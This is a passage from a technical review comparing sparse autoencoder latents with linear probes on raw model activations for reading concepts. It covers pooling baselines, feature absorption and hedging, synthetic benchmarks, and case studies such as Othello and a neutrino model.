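Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, using JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. Their 113 datasets contained texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. They tested four conditions in which they expected probes on raw activations to perform poorly: few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts (covariate shift).

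They imagined a practitioner who already has five ways of training a classifier on raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the main principal components
- nearest neighbours
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues use a design they call the "quiver of arrows". They give each method ten hyperparameter settings. For each dataset, they choose the method with the highest validation AUC, as a practitioner would, and record its test AUC. They then add SAE probes to the list of methods and repeat the procedure. The change in test AUC measures what the practitioner gains from having SAEs.

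Choosing a probe by its validation performance does not work when the validation texts misrepresent the test texts, because labels are wrong or the kind of text changes. In those two conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activation.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 training texts, balanced classes | slightly lower AUC |
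| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive texts | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | no meaningful gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | lower AUC on average |

SAE probes did well on some validation sets. The procedure picked one for 14 of the 113 datasets under standard conditions and for up to 40 in the harder conditions, but the test scores did not confirm these choices.

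Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probes on the later designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Those SAEs came from SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark whose sparse probing test pools the latents over each text's tokens before probing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite SAEBench for a similar finding that SAEs that reconstruct better at a given sparsity are not reliably better at detecting concepts. They also cite work in which rescaling the activations to equal variance in every principal direction improved sparse probing but worsened reconstruction. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error may therefore not be the best one for probing.

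### Texts unlike the training texts

To test probes under covariate shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained them on eight datasets and tested each on 300 altered texts. They translated the texts of three datasets into other languages. For another three, they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The test texts for the remaining two came from an existing collection of harder examples for judging grammar and logical entailment.

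They considered two explanations for the SAE probes' weakness. The probes might rely on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the label in training, or the relevant latents might themselves fail on the new texts. To test the first, they took three datasets where SAE probes did badly and had a language model describe the top eight latents for each. A second language model ranked the latents by relevance, and they dropped the least relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. On the third dataset, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, they conclude that the probe needed all eight. (They print a rise of 0.077 after pruning for this dataset, which fits that conclusion only if they meant a fall.)

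The gains were small compared with the losses from changing the texts. The "living room" latent described earlier, which does not respond to French, is an example of the second explanation. A logistic regression on the raw activation can combine any directions that carry over between languages, even if no latent corresponds to them.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to practical use, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested probes on new kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They had hoped that a probe on a few interpretable latents would be less likely to pick up minor accidental correlations. The SAE probes did worse than linear probes on raw activations, which the team found were very accurate and needed little compute. Partly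 because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The two studies used different data but are not fully independent, because they share authors, including Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

### An earlier, more positive result

A few months before their paper, Kantamneni and Engels had reported the opposite conclusion in a LessWrong post, that SAEs were useful for probing. They used over 60 datasets, the same layer of the same model as in the paper, and the 100 latents that differed most between the classes. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training texts. When 30% of the training labels were flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and at higher noise levels on more than 60%.

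They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. Part of the difference comes from what they counted, since a win rate doesn't measure the size of the losses. The post reports that SAE probes both won and lost by the largest margins when data were scarce.

Suppose that on ten datasets the SAE probe is better than the raw-activation probe by 0.05 on three and worse by 0.05 on seven, a win rate of 30%. Compared with always using the raw-activation probe, a practitioner who always chose the better probe would gain 0.015 on average, and one who chose at random would lose 0.01. To break even, the practitioner has to choose correctly 70% of the time, using validation data that may be only a handful of texts. The quiver of arrows measures whether validation scores are good enough for this,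 and in these experiments they were not.

The post's method was also biased in both directions. Subhash and Josh picked the best baseline for each dataset by test score, which favored the baselines. They also picked their SAE, the widest available, by how often it won on test scores, which favored the SAE probes. In the paper, they use validation scores where they can.

The reversal on label noise is harder to explain. The post and the paper both used logistic regression as the baseline, but the paper's SAE had about 16,000 latents instead of a million, its probe used a different weight penalty, and the paper covered nearly twice as many datasets. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell which removed the advantage. Probes on very wide SAEs may still resist wrong labels better on some kinds of dataset. In the post, the clearest gains came from detecting whether a text contains a particular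 phrase, where one latent is often enough to classify the text.

### Pooling over tokens

All the results in the paper so far use the last token, unlike the first well-known comparison. In October 2024 Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, described preliminary work at Anthropic in which SAE probes slightly outperformed raw probes. They asked readers to treat it like an informal talk at a lab meeting. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the study used a single dataset and took the maximum of each latent over all tokens of a text. It did the same with each entry of the raw activation for the baseline.

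Taking the maximum of each entry over a text's tokens suits latents better than raw activations. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum records whether it fired anywhere in the text, and how strongly. An entry of the raw activation mixes many concepts and varies on every token, so combining maxima from different tokens gives a vector that describes none of them. For example, let a concept's direction be $(1,1)$ and let a text have two tokens with activations $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The reading along the concept's direction is 0 on both tokens, but the maximum of each entry gives $(1,1)$, which has a reading of 2, as if the concept were strongly present.

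Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this baseline works poorly and replaced it with attention pooling. The new probe learns two vectors. One, $q$, determines how much weight each token $t$ gets, and the other, $v$, reads the concept:

$$\text{score}=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

In a three-token text where only the second token mentions a living room, the readings $x_t\cdot v$ might be −1, 3 and −1, and the values of $x_t\cdot q$ might be 0, 4 and 0. The second token then gets about 96% of the weight, and the score is about 2.9. A probe on the last token alone would score −1, and a plain average of the three readings would give 0.33.

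The reported experiments use 60 randomly chosen datasets and 128 latents in the pooled SAE probes. Each win rate below is the share of datasets on which the SAE probe beat the baseline.

| SAE probe | Raw baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, by validation score | Better of last token and attention pooling, by validation score | 8.7% |

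Pooling made the SAE probes appear nine times as successful, but a better baseline removed more than half of the apparent gain. The comparison in the second row changes both the features and the tokens used, because the SAE probe draws directly on latents from the whole text and the raw probe uses activations from only the last token.

These percentages come from small counts. None of the three corresponds to a whole number of datasets out of 60, but they match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 exactly. If the total was 46, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets. The drop shows that the baseline matters but doesn't measure precisely how much. The pooled SAE probe still wins on a few datasets.

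### Why positive and negative findings can both hold

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE probes beat raw probes on safety-related classification tasks. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, these SAE probes combined several tokens, used all the latents instead of a selection, and recorded only whether each latent fired. The raw baseline used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced latents to on or off in their own setting, they found no significant benefit.

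Lamsiyah and colleagues argue in their October 2026 survey that the disagreement between the two papers should not be attributed entirely to pooling. Both papers examined pooling, so its presence alone cannot explain why they disagree. The experiment with attention pooling shows that the choice of baseline affects the results within one study. Attributing the difference between the two studies to the baseline would require a comparison that matches the model, the data, the selection of latents and the classifier.

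| Study | Probe on latents | Raw baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (2024) | maximum over tokens | maximum of each entry over tokens | latents slightly ahead |
| Gallifant and colleagues | whole code, on or off, several tokens | last token | latents ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 latents, last token | last token | raw activation ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 128 latents, pooled or last token | attention pooling or last token | raw activation ahead on most datasets |

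The rows in the table are consistent with each other. A probe on the whole code with access to many tokens can outperform a raw-activation probe with access to one, while a probe on 128 latents at the last token does worse than that same raw probe. The table lacks a comparison between the whole code and the raw activations with attention pooling for both, which would settle most of the dispute. Until someone runs that comparison on the tasks where Gallifant and colleagues found an advantage, their result supports the claim that SAE probes are good classifiers, but not the claim that the SAE made the concepts easier to read.

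The survey applies a similar standard to any claim that latents are good predictors. Held-out accuracy compared with a relevant baseline counts as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires tests of generalisation and calibration, the same supervision for both methods, and checks that no information about the test labels leaked into training.

### Probes on the whole code

Studies from 2026 give some evidence on whether the full SAE code keeps the information that a probe can read from raw activations. In the comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues described earlier, probes on SAE codes from Gemma 2 2B scored about one percentage point lower than probes on raw activations.

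Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained linear probes on three image models to distinguish 100 classes of everyday images. Of the three, DINOv3 learns from images alone, while CLIP and BLIP2 learn from images and text. The table covers their TopK SAEs that have eight latents per activation entry and let at most $K$ latents fire on an image.

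| Model | Raw activation | Code, $K=10$ | Code, $K=32$ | Code, $K=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.08% | 90.05% | 91.54% | 91.77% |
| CLIP | 89.83% | 72.06% | 84.55% | 86.84% |
| BLIP2 | 96.49% | 90.75% | 94.55% | 94.82% |

Probes on the raw activation score higher than probes on latents in every row, and the gap narrows as more latents fire. Filus and Pokuciński tested 18 SAEs on DINOv3 and 18 on CLIP, and all 36 codes scored below the raw activation. The closest came within 0.7 points for DINOv3 and 1.6 for CLIP. With enough active latents, these codes keep most, but not all, of the information that a linear probe can read from the raw activation.

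The exact gaps are less reliable than the ranking. Filus and Pokuciński used one fixed weight penalty and stopped the fitting after 25 iterations, which may have lowered the accuracy of probes with eight times as many weights. They trained these probes to prepare another experiment and report the accuracies in an appendix that is not part of the peer-reviewed version.

At $K=10$, the DINOv3 and CLIP codes reconstruct about equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.72 and 0.70, but the probe's score drops by 3 points with the DINOv3 code and by 18 with the CLIP code. This fits the earlier argument that the drop depends on the part of the reconstruction error that lies along the probe's weights, rather than on the overall size of the error.

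In language models, overall reconstruction scores can be even less informative. Delisle and Tan studied massive activations, very large values in a few entries that put most of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. An SAE could therefore reconstruct a concept in the remaining directions badly and still have a high overall score.

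An SAE can also reconstruct much better without becoming easier to probe. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the ReLU in trained SAEs with a curve whose shape the SAE learns, then trained the SAEs further. This cut reconstruction error by about 35% on an SAE for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents. To check that such gains do not harm the latents, they trained probes on all the latents of a similar SAE with 16,384 latents, using SAEBench's eight classification tasks. Average accuracy was 93.69% before the change and 93.71% after it, and accuracy on each task changed by at most 0.3 points.

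Yin and colleagues did not test a probe on raw activations, so we can't tell from these accuracies whether the SAE helped or hurt. Some tasks also leave almost no room for improvement. Both versions scored 99.96% on European Parliament proceedings, for example.

### Discovery instead of detection

Defenders of SAEs reply that detecting known concepts is the wrong test. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Training a linear probe requires labels, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas training an SAE does not. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable vocabulary of latents can support exploration beyond predefined tasks.

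Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve probing only slightly, because linear probes on raw activations are already very good. Losing to raw-activation probes is therefore weak evidence that the latents are wrong. But if a dictionary contained an accurate latent for a concept, a probe on that latent should do well with very few labeled examples. Across the 113 datasets, probes on latents had no average advantage when data was scarce. Either many of the labeled concepts have no such latent, or a handful of examples is not enough to find it.

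Two case studies by Kantamneni and colleagues test discovery more directly. In one, the task is to classify whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led them to find a flaw in the dataset, where the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

The other case is CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled for grammatical correctness. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic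 regression on raw activations.

This is the paper's most favourable result for latents, but over all the sentences, the latent and both probes matched the majority's judgements about equally often. Any advantage the latent had on mislabelled sentences must therefore have been offset by lower accuracy on correctly labelled ones. The 25% figure is also uncertain. The combined judgement of five linguistics students in the original CoLA study disagreed with only 13% of the labels, and Subhash and Josh note that the language models' judgements depended on the wording of the prompt.

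In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could have revealed the same problem. They ran the raw probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. But they thought to check only after seeing the problem in the latent. They also note that a raw probe yields one direction per label, whereas an SAE probe splits into several latents that someone can inspect separately. Inspecting the latents might reveal a flaw that is only the third most important clue, which someone inspecting the raw probe could miss. These are plausible advantages for discovery, but two case studies are too few to establish how often they matter.

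The reply does not dispute the negative results on detection, since it concedes that a linear probe is the right tool for a labelled concept. This limits the case for using latents as permanent monitors, because someone who discovers a new concept through a latent can then label examples of it and train a probe on the raw activation. The reply also gives no reason to think that a discovered latent fires on every instance of its concept, or that its description is right. Korznikov and colleagues found that random dictionaries also produce latents that correlate with familiar concepts, so discovery needs its own controls.

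## Reading a concept from a single latent

A concept is linearly readable in the strictest sense if one latent and one threshold are enough to predict it. The obvious threshold is zero, which means predicting the concept whenever the latent fires.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 texts are French, and compare two latents that always fire at the same strength.

| Latent | Fires on French texts | Fires on other texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
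|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 98% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| B | 500 | 5,700 | 8% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Anyone who inspects the texts on which latent A fires will find French nearly every time, and may not notice that it misses 300 French texts. AUC does not reveal the problem either. For a latent that is either on or off, it equals

$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{\text{recall}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

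where the false-alarm rate is the share of non-French texts on which the latent fires. Latents A and B have the same AUC because they have the same difference between the two rates. If a latent like B fired more strongly on French, a higher cut-off would improve its precision. No cut-off can improve A's recall, because its value is zero both on the French texts it misses and on most texts in other languages.

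### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied such misses using the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to label. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They trained a logistic probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, then picked the latent whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weights. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, the F1 of the chosen latents varied widely, and no SAE matched the probes.

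In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 detects words that begin with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the S probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". The dictionary direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

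Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time to find out which one the model's answer depended on. They measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong ones. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, in which a specific latent incorporates the direction of a more general concept and the general latent does not activate. Feature splitting divides a concept into recognisable parts, such as capital L and lower-case l, whereas absorption leaves the general latent with exceptions that look arbitrary.

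### Why training favours absorption

Let $g_S$ be the vector for "starts with S" and $g_{\text{short}}$ the vector for the word "short", perpendicular and of length 1. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so its activation is $g_S+g_{\text{short}}$. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

$$u_1=g_S-\delta\,g_{\text{short}},\quad u_2=g_{\text{short}},\quad d_1=g_S,\quad d_2=g_{\text{short}}+\delta\,g_S$$

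Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the encoder weights and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the dictionary directions.

| Word | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "snake" | $g_S$ | 1 | 0 | $g_S$ |
| "short" | $g_S+g_{\text{short}}$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $g_S+g_{\text{short}}$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the latents on "short" is $2-\delta$. If "short" has probability $p_{\text{short}}$ and other S words have probability $p_{\text{other}}$, the average L1 penalty is

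$$p_{\text{short}}\,(2-\delta)+p_{\text{other}}$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. With probabilities of 5% and 20%, the penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

In the proof, $d_2$ can grow longer than 1, which by itself lowers an L1 penalty. But absorption also lowers the penalty if all dictionary directions must have length 1. Latent 2 then has to fire at 1.41 on "short", which still adds less to the penalty than two latents firing at 1. If the penalty counts firing latents instead, absorption reduces the count by one. In a TopK SAE, it frees a place for another latent.

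At full absorption, the pre-activation of latent 1 is 0 on both "short" and "dog", so lowering the cut-off or reading the pre-activation cannot separate them. A probe on both latents can, because latent 1 plus $\delta$ times latent 2 equals 1 on both S words and 0 on "dog". Absorption can therefore make a single latent miss examples of a concept that is still perfectly readable from the whole code. With many absorbing latents, though, the probe requires a weight for each of them.

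Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training small SAEs on four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made one concept, present in 5% of samples, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common concept stopped firing whenever both were present, so it had perfect precision but 80% recall.

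Absorption can occur even when one concept does not always imply the other. When the rarer concept appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the common concept's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on samples containing both. Varying the strength of the common concept also produced partial absorption. Its latent fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and did not fire when the common concept's strength fell to 0.75.

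### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latent or latents for a letter. They then find words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. Such a word counts as absorbed if another latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

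*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and it varied greatly between letters. The measured rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The measurement also doesn't cover layers after 17 in Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives the answer, and changing the latents at the original word has little effect.

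Choosing a different L0 does not solve the problem. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also depended on the letter. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single L0 gives the best latent for every concept.

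### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption mixes a general concept into a specific latent. Feature hedging, a different kind of mixing, arises when an SAE has too few latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) explains that in that case, minimising squared error encourages the SAE to combine several true concepts in one latent.

For example, take an SAE with a latent for French and none for legal texts. Suppose that 40% of French texts are legal, compared with 10% of the others, and that both concepts have strength 1 and perpendicular vectors. The SAE can add a constant 0.1 of the legal direction to every reconstruction, which is the best guess for texts that are not French. For French texts the best guess is 0.4, so the French latent reduces the error by adding the missing 0.3:

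$$d_{\text{French}}=g_{\text{French}}+0.3\,g_{\text{legal}}$$

This cuts the squared error on French texts from 0.33 to 0.24. If the concepts were independent, the constant would be enough, and including the legal direction in the latent would not reduce the error further.

If the encoder weights equal this direction, the latent has a pre-activation of 0.27 on an English contract. With a cut-off of zero, it fires on every legal text and every French text. If 5% of all texts are French, its precision for French is only 34%. A cut-off of 0.5 would fix this example, because French texts score at least 0.97. But if French varied in strength, a weakly French text could score as low as an English contract, and no cut-off would then separate the two.

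An L0 that is too low can cause the same mixing even in a wide SAE. If only one latent may fire on a French contract and the French latent does, a separate latent for legal texts cannot fire. The French latent then again reduces the error by including some of the legal direction. An L0 that is too high instead lowers precision. With a fixed quota, once the latents for the concepts present have fired, there is room for others that respond only to interference.

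### SynthSAEBench

In a language model, a mismatch between a latent and a label might mean that the model does not represent the concept linearly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rule this out by generating activations as weighted sums of 16,384 known concept vectors in 768 dimensions, with 34 concepts active on average. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies in which a more specific concept can be active only if its parent is. Other concepts are correlated, and a few are much more common than the rest. They estimate that the vectors overlap about as much as a billion concept vectors would in Gemma 2 2B.

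They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched each latent to the concept whose vector was closest to its dictionary direction, counted every firing as a prediction that the concept was present, and averaged F1 over the latents. For comparison, they trained logistic probes on the activations to detect the 4,096 most common concepts.

The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while the probes averaged 0.974, with a mean precision of 98.0% and a mean recall of 96.8%. The probes' AUC was 0.9999, so they ranked examples almost perfectly but still misclassified some at the cut-off. As in Gemma Scope, a higher L0 raised the SAEs' recall and lowered their precision.

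The gap of 0.09 partly reflects how the probes and latents were compared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate cut-off for each probe to maximise F1 on labelled data, but used a cut-off of zero for every latent. Tuning the latents' cut-offs could remove some false alarms from weak activations, though it could not recover misses. The two averages may also cover different concepts. A fairer comparison would tune the latents' cut-offs on the same data as the probes' and score both on the same concepts.

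Matryoshka SAEs gave the best results, although they explained less variance than the other designs. They have to reconstruct each activation four times, using the first 128, 512, 2,048 and then all 4,096 latents. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. It also discourages absorption, because the early latents have to work without the more specific ones that come later.

Matching pursuit, by contrast, explained the most variance, but its latents had low F1 scores and its directions matched the true ones poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its F1 fell. They conclude that it uses chance overlaps between vectors to improve the reconstruction without finding the true concepts. Its low added loss on Qwen3-4B in Vompa's comparison therefore does not mean that its latents are easier to read.

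Stronger correlations between concepts in the data slightly lowered every SAE's F1, as one would expect from hedging. Making each concept's strength more variable also lowered it, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, because the concepts in their data are linear by construction. Their experiment shows that poor latents are not evidence against a linear representation, but it cannot establish that the same cause explains poor latents in language models, where some concepts may not be linear. They also deliberately made the benchmark hard, with four concepts for every latent. They reason that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

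### Board positions as ground truth

Board games provide known labels without artificial activations. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in random games of Othello. The model receives only the moves, but under the rules these determine the state of all 64 squares after each one, so an experimenter can check each latent against the true board.

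For square colours, Du and colleagues trained SAEs from ten random starting points and selected up to 50 latents per SAE with an AUC above 0.7. In the first layer, these latents mostly tracked corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, they also tracked the central squares, where pieces change colour often. Linear probes became more accurate with each layer. Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs give more robust and better separated features than probes.

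Their comparison only weakly supports this. A latent with no false alarms reaches an AUC of 0.7 by firing on 40% of positive cases. A latent that only tracks how far the game has progressed would also do better than chance at predicting whether a square is empty, because the board fills up. The probe maps count neurons whose weights resemble the probes, rather than showing how well anything predicts the board, so they measure something different from the latent maps.

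Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable pieces, which the opponent can no longer flip. Across 104,000 board states, such latents were most common in layers 2 to 4. The results varied between two random starting points, and they suggest that the latents may respond to arrangements of edges and corners instead. Their label for stability is also questionable, because it counts any edge piece next to a stable piece as stable, whatever the colours. A white piece next to a black corner can still flip if Black plays on its other side, so a latent that tracked true stability would be marked wrong on such pieces.

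### Adding an adjective

A latent can also pass a test on one kind of phrase and fail when the phrase changes slightly. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents that fire on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the second sentence to keep the noun's latents and add some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs did roughly this in synthetic data with known concepts.

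In language models, adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns typically turned off 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the bare noun. The share rose with the number of adjectives, and often with depth. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active when Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to an earlier layer. Most of these latents had pre-activations near zero on the noun, so their signal had faded rather than turned strongly negative.

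Absorption could explain some of the losses, since a latent for yellow tools might activate in place of one for tools. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar trends. Bolik and colleagues also consider interference too small to account for the losses on its own. Some losses may be correct. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop activating when an adjective comes between them. We also cannot tell from the overall percentage whether a latent that someone would label "shovel" is among those lost.

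The same mismatch appears in comparisons between words. Bolik and colleagues measured how similar two words are by how much their sets of active latents overlap. Grouping words by this overlap broadly recovered human categories such as birds, but slightly less well than grouping them by the cosine similarity of their raw activations. Within a category, the overlap barely correlated with human judgements of how typical each member is. Raw activations also did poorly on typicality, so this failure may come from the model rather than the SAE.

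### Readable by a probe, but not from any latent

When no latent detects a concept, the concept may be missing from the activation, or the SAE may spread it over many latents. The latents may also divide the inputs differently from the label. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that help to tell these cases apart. The examples come from PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. PolarBERT summarises each event in an activation with 256 entries, and the SAEs trained on these activations have 1,024 latents.

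One concept was whether PolarBERT's estimate of the direction had a large or a small error. A linear probe on the raw activation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.925, so the information was linearly readable, but no single latent passed validation. The validation was stricter than the probe's test. A latent needed an AUC of at least 0.75 on one set of events and had to be confirmed on another. It also had to distinguish large from small errors among events with similar brightness, pulse count and direction.

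The table compares linear predictions of an event's shape from the raw activation, the whole code and the best single latent, scored by $R^2$ on held-out events. The last column shows how many selected latents a probe needed to reach 90% of the whole code's score.

| Property | Raw activation | Whole code | Best latent | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
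| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the code predicts as well as the raw activation, so the SAE has kept the information and spread it over many latents. For the concentration of charge, the SAE has also lost some of the information. The numbers in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method adds latents step by step and can miss a better combination.

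The latents that passed show how an SAE can divide inputs differently from the way labels do. The best one distinguished bright events with little noise from dim, noisy ones with an AUC of 0.911. Among events with little noise, it also separated bright from dim with an AUC of 0.821, so it combines two properties that a physicist would label separately. No latent passed as a detector of brightness alone. One latent's average value rose steadily with brightness, but it separated individual bright events from dim ones with an AUC of only 0.53.

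Even the best latent was of limited use for selecting events with small errors, because it fired on only about 14% of events. Selecting the best 20% would have meant choosing the remaining 6% or so from events that all had the value zero.

Failure in one SAE is also weak evidence of failure in other layers or training runs. In the last layer, no latent detected an event's depth in the ice with an AUC above 0.6, but a latent in an SAE for layer 2 reached 0.986. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained four SAEs on the last layer that differed only in their random starting point. The latent for bright events with little noise had a counterpart in all four and passed every control in three. A latent for noisy events passed every control in only one.

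## The effect of dictionary width

If no latent detects a concept, an obvious remedy is to train a wider SAE. When an SAE has few latents, training reduces the reconstruction error most by assigning them to common concepts. Suppose all concepts have equal strength and perpendicular vectors, so the most common ones get one latent each. The 50,000th most common concept then has no latent in an SAE of width 16,384 but has one at width 65,536. On this account, a wider SAE makes rare concepts readable without changing how readable the others are.

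The extra latents can also go to concepts that the SAE already covers. Where a narrow SAE has one latent for French, a wider SAE might have separate latents for French news, French recipes and French contracts. Widening can therefore make a concept harder to read from one latent and leave it just as readable from the whole code. (Testing whether the code separates a fixed set of texts would not reveal the difference, because a longer code makes any labels easier to separate.)

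### Splitting and composition

Bricken and colleagues called this division of a broad latent into narrower ones feature splitting. One of their latents responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three such latents instead of one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found that a larger SAE also had latents for rarer concepts, such as individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

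In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They then added single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already has something similar, which the sum counts twice. The cosine between the added latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE largely predicted the outcome. Additions mostly improved the reconstruction when this cosine was below about 0.7.

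Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%, so much of the extra width captured information that the smaller SAE had missed.

Some of the other latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with pictures of three shapes in three colours. Six latents can describe every picture, but two have to fire each time, for example "blue" and "square". With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine latents, although they add no information. If all combinations are equally common,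 the best of these nine latents for "blue" fires on a third of blue pictures and has an F1 of 0.5.

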